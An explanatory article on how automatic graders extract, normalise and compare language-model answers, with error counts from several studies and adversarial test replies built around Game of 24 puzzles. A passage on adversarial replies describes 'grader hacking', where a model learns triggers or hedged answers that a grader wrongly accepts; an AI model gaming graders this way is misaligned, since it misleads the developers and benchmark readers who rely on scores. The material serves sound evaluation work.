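# Testing answer parsers and scorers with adversarial replies: prose-wrapped answers, embedded expressions and hedged claims of impossibility

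## How an automatic grader turns a reply into a score

An automatic grader is a program that reads a language model's reply to a question and returns a score, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Language models reply in free text, and two replies with the same answer may share few words, so the grader has to find the answer before it can judge it. The parser is the part of the grader that extracts the answer and converts it into a form that can be compared with the correct answer. Papers on the subject also use "verifier", "scorer", "checker" or "judge" for the whole grader.

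Automatic graders sometimes reject correct answers in an unfamiliar format or give credit to replies that contain no answer. Developers can look for these mistakes by running a grader on replies whose correct scores they already know, including some written to trigger errors.

Two small puzzles from the Game of 24 show most of the difficulties. In this game, the player uses each of four numbers exactly once and combines them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach 24. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) is one of several works that use the game to test language models. The first puzzle gives the numbers 4, 4, 6 and 12. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, print two solutions, (12-4-4)\*6 and 4\*(12/(6-4)). The second puzzle gives 1, 1, 1 and 1, and has no solution because four ones can make at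 most 4, as 1+1+1+1 or (1+1)\*(1+1). For number sets where the impossibility is less obvious, Peng and colleagues have a program try every possible expression, using exact fractions to avoid rounding errors, and they label a set unsolvable only when the search finds no solution.

### From reply to verdict

Graders that use a stored reference answer mostly follow the same three steps. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes them as extracting a piece of text, normalising it and comparing it with the reference. The documentation of Math-Verify, a widely used grading library from Hugging Face, also describes extracting the answer, converting it to a common representation and comparing it, according to the copy at Ecosyste.ms.

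Peng and colleagues reproduce a reply that the model DeepSeek-V3.2-R gave to the first puzzle. The reply starts with a plan to make 4 from 12, 4 and 4 and multiply it by 6. It then works through 12-4=8, 8-4=4 and 4×6=24, gives the expression (12-4-4)×6 in a sentence, and ends with (12-4-4)\*6 on its own line.

Extraction means choosing one stretch of this text as the answer. The candidates are three equations, several loose numbers and the expression in two notations. Some graders take the last formula in the reply. Others require a marker, such as a tag, a set phrase or the typesetting command \boxed, which draws a box around a final result. The grader in *Omni-R1* (2026), a paper on models that reason over images and text, searches for the words "Final Answer:". PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.countdown* is stricter. It grades Countdown, a relative of the Game of 24 with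 a variable target, and reads only the text between opening and closing answer tags. The DeepSeek reply, as Peng and colleagues print it, has no such tags and would score 0 there, even though its arithmetic is right.

Normalisation removes differences that should not affect the verdict. The *Omni-R1* grader strips spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer is". Many graders also convert the text into a mathematical object with SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, so that 14+7√2 and 7√2+14 count as the same answer. PyTorch's Countdown grader only trims the ends of the extracted text, then requires every character to be a digit, a space, a full stop, a parenthesis or one of the signs +, -, \* and /. Inside answer tags, (12-4-4)\*6 passes this check, but (12-4-4)×6 fails because of its multiplication sign, and "(12-4-4)\*6 = 24" fails because of the equals sign.

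A grader must parse the reference answer as carefully as the reply. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on a model trained for mathematics and code, describes a grader that puts the reference inside a \boxed command before parsing it, because parsing the bare reference could change the expression.

The grader then compares the answer with what it has stored. The simplest method checks whether the two strings are identical. On the first puzzle, this would reject the correct answer (12-4-4)\*6 if the stored answer were 4\*(12/(6-4)). PyTorch's grader therefore stores the target and the permitted numbers instead of a solution. It checks the numbers in the expression against the list, calculates the result and accepts it if it lies within a billionth of the target. For ordinary mathematics questions, graders tend to try several comparisons in turn. *Omni-R1* first compares the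 answers numerically if both are numbers, then tries symbolic equivalence and then cautious text matching, with a few special rules for cases such as multiple-choice letters. The Skywork grader first checks whether the strings are identical and uses Math-Verify's symbolic comparison only if they are not.

Any of the three steps can fail on its own. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples of all three failures from the former grader of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. That grader expected every reply to end with the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct."

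| Step | What the reply contained | What the former grader did |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "So it's" followed by the fraction 1/9 | found no answer |
| Normalisation | 100% | could not convert it |
| Normalisation | the equation 2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0 | reduced it to 0 |
| Comparison | 1/3, against 0.333333 | treated them as different |
| Comparison | k = 1, against 1 | treated them as different |

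The parser runs before the comparison, so if it passes on a 0 instead of an equation, improving the comparison cannot recover the equation. Someone who looks only at the final verdict cannot tell which step failed.

### Rules and models as graders

The graders described so far are rule-based, meaning they are ordinary code that uses text patterns, normalisation rules and numeric or symbolic comparisons. They always give the same text the same score, take little compute to run, and handle the forms of answer their programmers foresaw.

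A model grader uses a language model to make the decision. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, print a typical prompt, which they used with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It contains the question, the reference answer and the answer extracted from the reply, with an instruction to judge whether the two answers are equivalent and a note that the model need not solve the question itself. A model can match "one ninth" to 1/9 without a rule for the case. But the three steps still apply. In this set-up the answer must still be extracted beforehand, and a program must read the verdict from the grader's text output, which is why the prompt prescribes a format for the final decision.

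OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation of a service the company is phasing out, describes both rule-based graders and model graders. The simplest rules are string checks. One returns 1 if the reply is identical to the reference, and another returns 1 if the reply contains it. If the second check looks for "24", it accepts the sentence "Four ones can never make 24", along with nearly any other reply that repeats the question. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, finds that rules for matching answers err mostly by rejecting correct answers and model graders mostly by accepting wrong ones, though there are exceptions on both sides.

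A third outcome is that the grader crashes or runs out of time and returns no verdict. The Skywork report mentions one publicly available grader that occasionally stalled. When a custom Python grader raises an error, OpenAI's service marks the result as invalid but still returns a grade of 0, the same as for a wrong answer. Xin separates grader failures from wrong answers and reports coverage, the share of inputs on which a grader returns a verdict.

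### Benchmark scores and training rewards

One of the two main uses of verdicts is to score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The model's published score is the average of its verdicts.

The other use of automatic graders is training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several replies to each question, an automatic grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write replies like the ones the grader accepted. Gupta and Joshi trace the term to the training recipe of the Tülu 3 models and credit DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing the method.

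The same code can score a benchmark and grade replies during training, as it does in OpenAI's service. A grading error on a benchmark distorts a number that someone can recompute later with a better grader, but an error in training affects the model itself, in ways that depend heavily on the kind of error.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A false acceptance is when a grader gives credit to a reply that should get none, and a false rejection is when it withholds credit from a reply that should get it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each, both from replies by the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One question asked for the sum 1 - 2 + 3 - 4 + ... - 100, which is -50. Qwen copied the series wrongly and then produced a string of empty answer boxes, but a model grader accepted the reply. Another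 question had the answer 448/15625. Qwen answered 0.028672, which is exactly equal, but a rule-based grader rejected it because it compared the answers as strings.

Suppose that a grader judges 1,000 replies, of which 600 are correct.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct replies | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong replies | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

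The grader reports an accuracy of 56%, where the truth is 60%. Its false rejection rate is 60 out of 600, or 10%, and its false acceptance rate is 20 out of 400, or 5%. Each rate has its own denominator: correct replies for the first, wrong replies for the second. Gupta and Joshi write the two as conditional probabilities, ρ⁻ for false rejection and ρ⁺ for false acceptance, and their formula for the expected reward gives the reported accuracy directly:

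reported accuracy = ρ⁺ + (1 - ρ⁺ - ρ⁻) × true accuracy

With the figures above, this is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.56. The factor 0.85 also shrinks the measured gap between models. If the grader made errors at the same rates on a second model's replies, a true accuracy of 90% would be measured as 81.5%, and the real lead of 30 points would be measured as 25.5.

The two kinds of error can cancel out in the overall score. If the grader had accepted 60 of the wrong replies instead of 20, it would have reported the true score of 60% despite making 120 wrong verdicts. Agreement with a known overall score is therefore poor evidence that a grader works.

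The formula also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the reply is correct. This is seldom true of real graders, because they misread particular notations and phrases. A model that often uses such a notation will be misgraded more often than one that rarely does, so the grader can change the models' ranking as well as the gaps between their scores.

### The grading contract

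The count above assumed that somebody knew which 600 replies were correct. Knowing that requires a grading contract, a stated rule for what form an answer may take and what counts as correct. Without one, a verdict can't be right or wrong. Cai and colleagues can count the rejection of 0.028672 as an error because they accept any answer equal in value to the correct one. If the instructions had asked for a fraction in lowest terms, the same rejection would be right.

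The two number games differ in whether the player must use every number. PyTorch's Countdown grader allows each number to be used *at most* once, so for 4, 4, 6 and 12 with a target of 24, the expression 4\*6 earns full marks. In the Game of 24, 4\*6 is wrong because it leaves out two of the numbers. *Meta Prompting for AI Systems* (2023) gives the stricter rules in a prompt that asks a model to solve 1,362 such puzzles with a program. Each solution must use every input number exactly once, use only the four operations, avoid division by zero and equal exactly 24. It adds that the program must not count a puzzle as solved just because an answer is present.

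A contract may also specify how the grader should handle an impossible problem. Peng and colleagues tell their graders to accept a fixed tag, "unsolvable", as the correct reply to a puzzle without a solution. PyTorch's Countdown grader has no rule for this case. It gives the word "impossible" between answer tags 0.1, the same partial reward that a wild guess gets for being in the right place.

Xin makes the contract part of the test procedure by recording in a table which kinds of input each grader is meant to handle. Rejecting an input outside that range does not count as a defect, so a routine that only tidies up strings is not at fault for failing to read a boxed answer. Xin concedes that these assignments are matters of judgement and publishes them so that others can dispute them. *AutoVerifier* (2026) states the contract rule by rule and lists the conditions under which a rule should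 abstain, including a missing final answer, conflicting final values and an expression that the program cannot parse.

A grader can also correctly apply a bad rule. The old leaderboard required a particular closing sentence, so a reply without it broke the rule. Hugging Face changed the grader because the ranking was supposed to measure mathematical ability, but the rule measured whether replies followed a format. Gupta and Joshi raise a deeper version of the problem. If the designer wants sound reasoning, accepting a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a false acceptance, even if the grader compared the answers correctly.

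For the first puzzle, the grader can use the contract in *Meta Prompting for AI Systems* and also require the reply to commit to a single expression. For the second, only a clear statement that no solution exists earns credit.

### What makes a reply adversarial

It is easy to write replies that are difficult to score under that contract. A reply can give the answer in prose, as in "Take both fours from twelve and multiply what is left by six." It can embed an expression in a sentence and leave the arithmetic to the grader, as in "The result is whatever (12-4-4)\*6 comes to." It can hedge, as in "It is (12-4-4)\*6, or perhaps (12-4)\*6", where the second expression equals 48. For the four ones, it can claim impossibility and still give an answer, as in "This cannot be done, so I suggest (1+1+1+1)\*6." A grader that checks only the value will accept that expression because it equals 24, even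 though it uses a 6 that the puzzle didn't supply.

A reply is adversarial because of its effect on a grader, however it came about. A tester may write such replies on purpose, as Xin does by changing a reference answer slightly and checking whether the grader still accepts it. They may turn up by chance, like the empty boxes that Cai and colleagues found. Or a model may learn them in training. If a grader accepts every reply with a certain phrase or format (a trigger), a model that happens to produce the trigger earns a reward and will produce it more often. OpenAI calls this "grader hacking" in its documentation. The reward alone is enough to reinforce the habit, so the model doesn't need to intend to deceive or know the grader's code.

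## Finding the answer in a reply written as prose

Most replies that reach a grader are worked solutions in ordinary sentences, not attempts to mislead, and the answer is somewhere among the intermediate results. A model can lose far more marks to a poor extraction rule than to its own mistakes in mathematics.

### The usual extraction rules

The simplest rule takes the last number in the reply, since solutions usually end with their result. If a question asks how many clips a shop sold and the correct answer is 72, the rule returns 6 for the reply "The total is 72 clips, or 6 dozen", and the grader rejects a correct answer. Taking the first number would work here, but it would fail on "12 bags of 6 clips make 72". The last-number rule can also accept a wrong answer, such as "The shop sold 80 clips, not 72", because 72 comes last.

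Many mathematics graders therefore look for a marker. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* (2025), adapted from a ByteDance script called math_dapo, contains two such rules. One finds the last \boxed{ in the text and counts opening and closing braces until they balance. Answers can contain braces themselves, so a pattern that stopped at the first closing brace would extract only \frac{1 from \boxed{\frac{1}{2}}. If the reply is cut off before the box closes, the function returns nothing.

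The default rule looks for the word "Answer" followed by a colon and takes the rest of the line. If several lines match, it uses the last. Before searching, the grader discards all but the final 300 characters of the reply. According to a comment in the code, the longest answer in MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, has 159 characters. The cut saves time and excludes any "Answer:" in the middle of the reasoning, but a model that writes "Answer: 72" and then adds a long check gets no credit. By default, an optional strict mode accepts only a box within the final 100 characters, so the 159-character answer could never pass. The content of the box must also match the reference character for character.

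Because the "Answer:" rule returns a whole line, normalisation has to reduce that line to the bare answer. The NVIDIA code deletes spaces and a list of words that includes "dollars", "hours", "students" and "childrentickets", the last presumably added for one particular question. "Answer: 72 students" becomes 72 and passes, but "Answer: 72 clips" becomes "72clips" and fails because "clips" isn't on the list. "\*\*Answer:\*\* 72" also fails, because two of the asterisks, which many models use for bold type, stay attached to the number.

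The table shows what each rule passes on when the correct answer is 72.

| Reply | Last number | Last box | Last "Answer:" line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total is 72 clips, or 6 dozen | 6 | nothing | nothing |
| The total is \boxed{72} clips, or 6 dozen | 6 | 72 | nothing |
| Answer: 72 clips | 72 | nothing | 72clips |
| \boxed{71}. I missed one, so \boxed{72} | 72 | 72 | nothing |

In the reply with two boxes, a rule that takes the first box returns 71, and a rule that takes the last returns 72. Some graders instead accept a reply if any candidate matches the reference, so they would accept this one whether the correct answer were 71 or 72, even though the two boxes contradict each other. Taking the last box treats the reply as a self-correction, which is reasonable here because the model explains what it missed. This is harder to defend when the two boxes appear side by side without comment,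 as they may in replies that offer several answers on purpose.

Another approach is a fallback chain, which tries a strict rule first and turns to looser ones if it finds nothing. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, describe a chain for multiple-choice questions. They wrote it after seeing models lose marks for correct answers in the wrong format. The function first strips leftover reasoning text and evens out capitals, punctuation and spaces. It then looks for the answer in this order:

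1. a reply that consists of the option letter alone;
2. the letter followed by the text of the option;
3. an answer near a phrase such as "the answer is" or "in conclusion";
4. a letter near the end of the reply, without a negation;
5. the exact text of the option in the first or last sentence, without a negation nearby.

The negation check is needed because explanations of multiple-choice answers often end by ruling options out. In "B fits the symptoms best. C is incorrect", the last letter is C. Warner and colleagues give "C is incorrect" and "not C" as examples of phrases the function should skip, which leaves B. But a check that relies on particular phrases will misclassify some replies, because people express negation in many ways. "C can't be ruled out" leaves C possible even though it contains a negative word, and "C would be a mistake" rejects C without using one.

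The chain is also known to mark a correct answer wrong if the answer appears only in the middle of a paragraph. It gives no credit when a reply pairs a wrong letter with the correct option text. Warner and colleagues call this a "problem", in quotation marks, perhaps because it's unclear what score such a reply deserves.

A developer can also use a language model to extract the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) tested xFinder, an extractor with versions of 8 billion and 500 million parameters. It receives the question, the options and the reply, and returns either an option letter or the tag "[No valid answer]". It can extract an answer from a sentence such as "The most probable answer may be C", where the paper's text patterns find none.

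### The same replies under different rules

Zhou's blog post *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) measures how much these choices matter. Zhou had two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, solve each MATH-500 problem eight times. The prompt told them to end with a line containing "Answer:" followed by the answer, but the models often put the answer in a box instead, as their earlier training had taught them to do.

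Zhou then graded the same replies in three ways. The first grader used math_dapo's "Answer:" rule, compared strings, and missed roughly 60 to 98% of the replies, depending on the model and benchmark. The second fell back on the boxed answer when it found no "Answer:" line. The third was Math-Verify, which extracts boxed answers and compares them symbolically. Zhou repeated the comparison after training the models to reason more briefly.

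| Model and stage | "Answer:" only | With box fallback | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| 8B, after training | 84.97% | 85.70% | 93.00% |
| 14B, before training | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| 14B, after training | 84.17% | 84.55% | 91.00% |

For the untrained 8B model, better extraction accounts for 59.6 points of the difference and symbolic comparison for another 18.2. Comparison matters much less on the 2024 AIME, whose answers are whole numbers. The fallback raised the 8B model's score there from 5.00% to 73.33%, and Math-Verify added 2.5 points.

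After training, the 8B model's score rose 66 points under the first grader but fell more than 3 points under Math-Verify. The training had taught the models to imitate the replies they gave when prompted to be brief, which cut a typical MATH-500 reply from about 4,900 tokens (word fragments) to about 2,050. It also led many replies to end in a plain "Answer:" line without a box. With its default settings, Math-Verify finds only numbers and arithmetic expressions that start with a digit on such lines, so it misses answers such as "Evelyn" or "north".

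Zhou therefore added a fourth grader. It runs Math-Verify on the reply, then puts whatever follows "Answer:" into a box and runs Math-Verify again, giving credit if either attempt succeeds. This recovered 129 of the trained 8B model's 4,000 replies and 219 of the 14B model's. Before the training, the second attempt had added at most 0.73 points. With the fourth grader, the 8B model's loss shrinks to less than a point, and the 14B model's loss of 3.5 points becomes a gain of at least 1.2. Two graders that share the same comparison code therefore give opposite results on whether the training harmed the 14B model's mathematics.

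The fourth grader also uses an any-match rule, so a reply that boxes 71 and then writes "Answer: 72" earns credit if either is correct. Math-Verify's extra acceptances also need checking. Zhou lists x^2 - 2x + 1 as a recovered answer where the reference is (x-1)^2. The two are equal, but if the question asked for a factorisation, a model could earn the mark by copying the expression from the question. Zhou compares the graders with one another, not with human verdicts, so the highest score isn't necessarily the most accurate.

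Molfese and colleagues compared extractors with human readers. They gave eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad knowledge test. Four annotators read a sample of 1,000 replies and recorded which option each reply gave, or that it gave no valid answer. The table shows the extractors' agreement with the annotators as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 100 when agreement is perfect.

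| Instruction to the model | Text patterns | xFinder, 8B | Annotators with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| No format required | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Reason step by step | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |
| Use a fixed answer format | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Follow worked examples | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

People had little trouble finding the answer in a long explanation, but both kinds of extractor did much worse on step-by-step replies than on replies in a fixed format. Agreement fell by 13.6 points for the text patterns and 8.7 points for xFinder.

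These errors can change a study's conclusion. With text patterns, the eight models averaged 57.7% on MMLU-Redux in the fixed format and 57.6% when they reasoned step by step, so reasoning seemed to bring no benefit. With xFinder, the averages were 58.0% and 60.3%. The text patterns found no answer in 8.2% of the step-by-step replies and 0.6% of the fixed-format replies. The study left out models above 8 billion parameters because of cost, so it doesn't show how often larger models' replies cause the same errors.

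When xFinder disagreed with the annotators, it had usually extracted a letter from a reply they considered invalid. In one case, a model explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then concluded "Answer: B. Africa". To test this, Molfese and colleagues took 1,000 replies and had another model replace the final answer with one that contradicted the reasoning. The larger xFinder flagged 1.9% of them as invalid and the smaller one 0.6%. On 1,000 replies that argued for several options at once, the larger flagged 10.9% and the smaller 0.9%.

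A missed flag leads to a false acceptance only if the letter that xFinder returns matches the reference. The figurine reply gets no credit either way, because Africa is wrong. If the contract counted the last stated answer, whatever came before it, the letter would be the right output.

In a different experiment, Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder ambiguous replies that didn't pick an option. On MMLU-Redux, the larger version still returned a letter for 15 to 59% of them, depending on the wording, and 68 to 75% of those letters were correct. Guessing among four options would be correct 25% of the time, so the extractor had apparently worked out the answer from the question. The evaluated model then gets credit for an answer the extractor produced. The smaller version returned a letter for up to 96.9% of the replies, but only 23 to 29% of its letters were correct, which looks more like guessing.

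### Error counts on real replies

Comparing scores shows that graders disagree, but counting their errors requires establishing which replies were correct. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *TinyV* for replies rejected by Prime Verifier, a rule-based grader widely used for training. They had a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 write four replies to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 replies that contained a boxed answer. Two language models then judged these replies again and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct.

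The figure of more than 38% is a share of the rejected replies, although the abstract describes it as a share of the model's responses. The model wrote over a million replies, so the 87,000 false rejections make up less than 9% of them. Xu and colleagues read 200 of the 87,000 themselves and found one mistake. This supports their count, but it doesn't show how many more false rejections there were among the other 139,000 rejected replies, which at least one of the two language models had marked wrong.

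The most common cause of these errors was ordinary language in either the boxed answer or the reference. Formatting differences such as missing spaces came next, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. Most of the errors probably arose after extraction, since every reply had a box and the parser could easily find it. But a model can still write prose inside a box, and \boxed{72 clips} is as hard to compare with the reference as "Answer: 72 clips".

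*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* includes a smaller count of false acceptances. Cai and colleagues compared a rule-based grader with a model grader on 500 MATH-500 items answered by Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Grader | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 52 (10.4%) | 0 (0%) |
| Model | 81 (16.2%) | 168 (33.6%) |

The percentages are shares of all 500 items, not of the correct or the wrong replies, so they understate the graders' error rates. Cai and colleagues don't give those two totals alongside the counts, but the counts set limits on them. At least 81 replies were correct, so at most 419 were wrong, and the model grader accepted at least 40% of the wrong replies. At least 168 were wrong, so at most 332 were correct, and the false rejection rate was at least 24% for the model grader and at least about 16% for the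 rule-based one.

The appendix with these counts doesn't name the model grader or explain how Cai and colleagues established the correct verdicts. In their example of a false rejection, they rely on a numerical equality check. If they used such a check throughout, the rule-based grader would almost never have shown a false acceptance, because two identical strings have the same value. The count of zero false acceptances is consistent with other studies of rule-based graders, but it may partly result from how the correct verdicts were established.

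### Strict or tolerant parsing

Developers disagree about how hard a grader should look for an answer. Those who favour strict parsing can argue that a reply that ignores an instruction to put "Answer:" on the last line has failed at something that matters in practice, since other programs that use the model's output also have to find the answer. A strict rule is also predictable, since anyone who reads NVIDIA's "Answer:" rule can work out which replies will pass. Every fallback gives a wrong reply another chance to be accepted, and Warner and colleagues expect that reinforcement learning may uncover further flaws in their parser "in the form of reward hacking". Letting a language model decide has other risks, such as accepting replies with no content, which Huang and colleagues studied. Strict parsing also does little harm if models keep to the format. In the fixed format, the text patterns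 that Molfese and colleagues tested agreed with human readers almost as well as xFinder did.

Those who favour tolerant parsing can reply that a benchmark should measure the ability it is named for. Qwen3's score of 18.55% on MATH-500 is a very poor measure of its mathematical ability. Strict parsing also affects some models more than others. Warner and colleagues found that smaller and medically tuned models ignored format instructions more often, although even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when asked for a concise answer. They also gave models a calculator and a code interpreter for medical calculations. GLM 4.7 did worse with these tools than without them on 219 questions, and in 46.6% of those cases its final message contained no answer in a readable format. GPT-5.1 did worse on 54 questions, none of them for that reason. A single score does not distinguish medical errors from formatting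 errors.

A required format may also affect the answer itself. In an example from Molfese and colleagues, a model answers a question about deserts correctly, with option C, when it writes freely, but chooses D when the prompt demands a fixed format. On science and mathematics questions, xFinder scored the eight models at 46.1% when they wrote freely and 43.6% in the fixed format. For strict parsing, a prompt could leave the reasoning free and fix only the last line. Zhou's prompt did that, but Qwen3 still put its answers in boxes.

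The arguments for tolerance are about how a reply presents its answer, but the most serious risks come from tolerance about whether it gives one. A parser can accept different formats and still require a clear answer. For example, it can read both a box and an "Answer:" line, as the fourth of Zhou's graders does, but withhold credit when they disagree. If the correct answer is 72, a reply that boxes 71 and ends with "Answer: 72" would then fail, unless the contract allows the last answer to replace earlier ones.

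Xu and colleagues propose another compromise, TinyV, a small language model that rechecks replies a rule-based grader has rejected. When Cai and colleagues used it in a training run, TinyV overturned 22.9% of the rejections they sent it. Most replies still need only the rule, which takes little compute. But because TinyV checks only rejections, it can't correct the rule's false acceptances, and its own mistakes can add more.

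Readers need to know which extraction rule a developer chose. Zhou recommends that reports of scores state the prompt, the extraction rule, the comparison method and the library version, because "We used math_verify" doesn't specify which settings were used. Zhou also advises using one grader for every model in a comparison. That is necessary but not always enough. In the 14B results, Math-Verify graded the model before and after training with identical code, and still reported a change in answer format as a loss of accuracy.

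## Graders that calculate the expressions they find

A grader often extracts a formula instead of a plain number, and it has to do some mathematics before it can compare the formula with the reference. This lets it accept a correct answer in an unexpected form, but it may also finish a calculation the model left undone.

### Testing whether two formulas are equal

A program first turns each formula into an expression tree, which has an operation at every branching point and numbers or variables at the ends. The tree for (12-4-4)\*6 has a multiplication at the top, with the 6 on one side and the subtractions on the other. The tree leaves out spaces, and it needs no parentheses because its shape records the order of operations.

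If two formulas are equal, their difference is 0. The grader can therefore subtract one tree from the other, simplify the difference with a computer algebra system such as SymPy, and accept the answer if the result is 0. This method is older than language-model graders. *Automated Symbolic and Numerical Testing of DLMF Formulae using Computer Algebra Systems* (2021) describes using the program Maple to check formulas from a mathematical reference work. For a correct formula, the difference between the two sides should simplify to 0, or their ratio to 1. Any other number might indicate a mistake in the formula. Often, though, Maple couldn't simplify the expression, so the check was inconclusive.

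Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2026), in *ASyMOB*, a benchmark of 35,368 problems in university-level symbolic mathematics, describe a complete grader of this kind. One of their reference answers is ½√x, but the program Mathematica solves the same problem as e^(½(log x - 2 log 2)). The two are identical, since e^(½ log x) is √x and e^(-log 2) is ½. To recognise such pairs, the grader works in four steps:

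1. A text pattern extracts the final answer, and the program removes formatting commands such as \boxed.
2. SymPy's LaTeX parser turns the answer into an expression tree. When it fails, which happened in about 9% of cases, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash translates the answer into SymPy's notation.
3. SymPy simplifies the difference between the answer and the reference. A result of 0 counts as a match, as does any constant if the question asked for an indefinite integral.
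4. The program replaces each variable with a random number in both formulas and compares the results. The two match if they differ by less than 0.002% in each of five attempts.

The last step works because different formulas rarely agree at a random point. For example, x² and 2x are equal only when x is 0 or 2. Substitution needs no simplification, so it can recognise equal formulas whose difference SymPy can't reduce to 0. But it can miss differences outside the points it samples. √(x²) equals x for every positive number but no negative one, so the verdict depends on the range the random numbers are drawn from. The fraction (x²-1)/(x+1) equals x-1 everywhere except at x = -1, where it is undefined, and random sampling will almost never pick that point. The annotation rules in *SCI-Verifier* (2025) treat that pair as equivalent anyway.

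Shalyt and colleagues use Gemini only as a translator, to keep the biases of language models out of the verdict. Gemini receives only the extracted formula. A bad translation could still cause a correct answer to be marked wrong or a wrong answer to be marked correct.

A grader's numerical tolerance can also let wrong answers pass. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, a simplified version of the grader for the Qwen2.5-Math models, treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000, as does one of the graders that Xin audited. Both would therefore accept 20,001 when the answer is 20,000. ModelScope's code also compares the reply with the reference answer divided by 100 and multiplied by 100, in case one of them is a percentage, so it accepts -0.5 and -5000 when the answer is -50.

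### Correct answers that symbolic comparison rejects

Simplification can fail even on known identities. To make its problems harder, *ASyMOB* inserts complicated ways of writing 1, such as sinh(log(Ax + √(A²x² + 1)))/(Ax). SymPy doesn't recognise two of the five hardest forms as equal to 1. Better software would help, but no program can decide equality for every formula built from familiar functions, as mathematicians have known since the 1960s.

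More often, the error occurs before the grader simplifies anything. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark whose answers are equations, sets, matrices and similar objects, and lists three correct answers that a SymPy-based check rejected.

| Reference | Reply |
|---|---|
| 1/(2π) · 1/(1+v²) · e^(-u/2), for u > 0 and real v | 1/(2π(v²+1)) · e^(-u/2), for u > 0 and real v |
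| -4ni, with an upright i | -4in, with an italic i |
| "The generating function is", then a formula with a product over n | the same formula with a product over m |

Aggarwal and colleagues blame the first two failures partly on the order of the terms. That is unlikely to be the whole cause, because SymPy sorts the terms of a sum and the factors of an ordinary product, so 1+v² and v²+1 become the same tree. The parser may instead have failed to handle the conditions on u and v, or to read the upright letters e and i as the usual constants. If so, a better equality test wouldn't have helped.

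ModelScope's code has similar weaknesses. When an answer begins with an opening parenthesis and ends with a closing one, the program removes both. This is harmless for (72), but it turns (x-1)(x+2) into x-1)(x+2, which is no longer a formula, so a model that writes the same factors in the opposite order gets no credit. To compare equations, the program subtracts the right side of each from the left and compares the results. If the reference is 2x+4y+z = 19, the reply 19 = 2x+4y+z produces the same expression with the opposite sign, so the grader rejects it. Checking whether the ratio of the two results is constant would fix this, and would also accept the equation with both sides doubled.

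One response is to combine graders. *CWM* (2025), on an open model for code research, describes a training reward that accepts an answer if either of two programs does. One is Math-Verify. The other rewrites the answer and the reference in many equivalent ways and checks whether the two share a form. The combined grader accepts correct answers that only one program can recognise, but it also accepts any wrong answer that either program accepts by mistake.

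Aggarwal and colleagues switched to a model grader, OpenAI's o3, and tested the decision on 200 answers where o3 and Math-Verify disagreed. Only Math-Verify had accepted 100 of these, and only o3 had accepted the other 100. Two people judged each answer, and the researchers kept the 168 on which both agreed. o3 was right about 158 of them (94%) and Math-Verify about the other 10.

These numbers also give a minimum for Math-Verify's false acceptances. The annotators found that 93 of the 168 answers did not match the reference. o3 made only 10 mistakes, so it must have rejected at least 83 of the 93, and Math-Verify must have accepted them because the two graders disagreed on every answer in the sample. These acceptances are an exception to the view that rule-based graders err mostly by rejecting correct answers. The count doesn't give an error rate, because the researchers deliberately picked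 equal numbers of each kind of disagreement.

Model graders can also give inconsistent verdicts. When Aggarwal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B compare eight answers in pairs, it sometimes judged one answer equal to a second and the second equal to a third, but not the first equal to the third.

### When the grader does the arithmetic

The sum 1 - 2 + 3 - 4 + ... + 99 - 100 equals -50. Suppose a model just copies the sum into a box and writes out the terms that the dots stand for, without evaluating it. ModelScope's grader detects that the content isn't a plain number and passes it to SymPy, which computes -50. The difference from the reference answer is 0, so the reply gets full marks.

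This verdict is defensible, because the boxed sum does equal -50 and mathematicians often leave answers unevaluated. Most would prefer 2^100 to the 31-digit number it stands for, and √2 is more accurate than any decimal. Published grading rules also tend to accept unsimplified answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* counts rejecting 12/36 for 1/3 as a grading error. The prompt for the model grader in *CoSineVerifier* (2025) accepts 96/33 for 32/11, and the rules in *SCI-Verifier* allow unsimplified fractions. A fraction is an unfinished division, and it's hard to say why a grader should accept that but reject the ninety-nine unfinished operations in the boxed sum.

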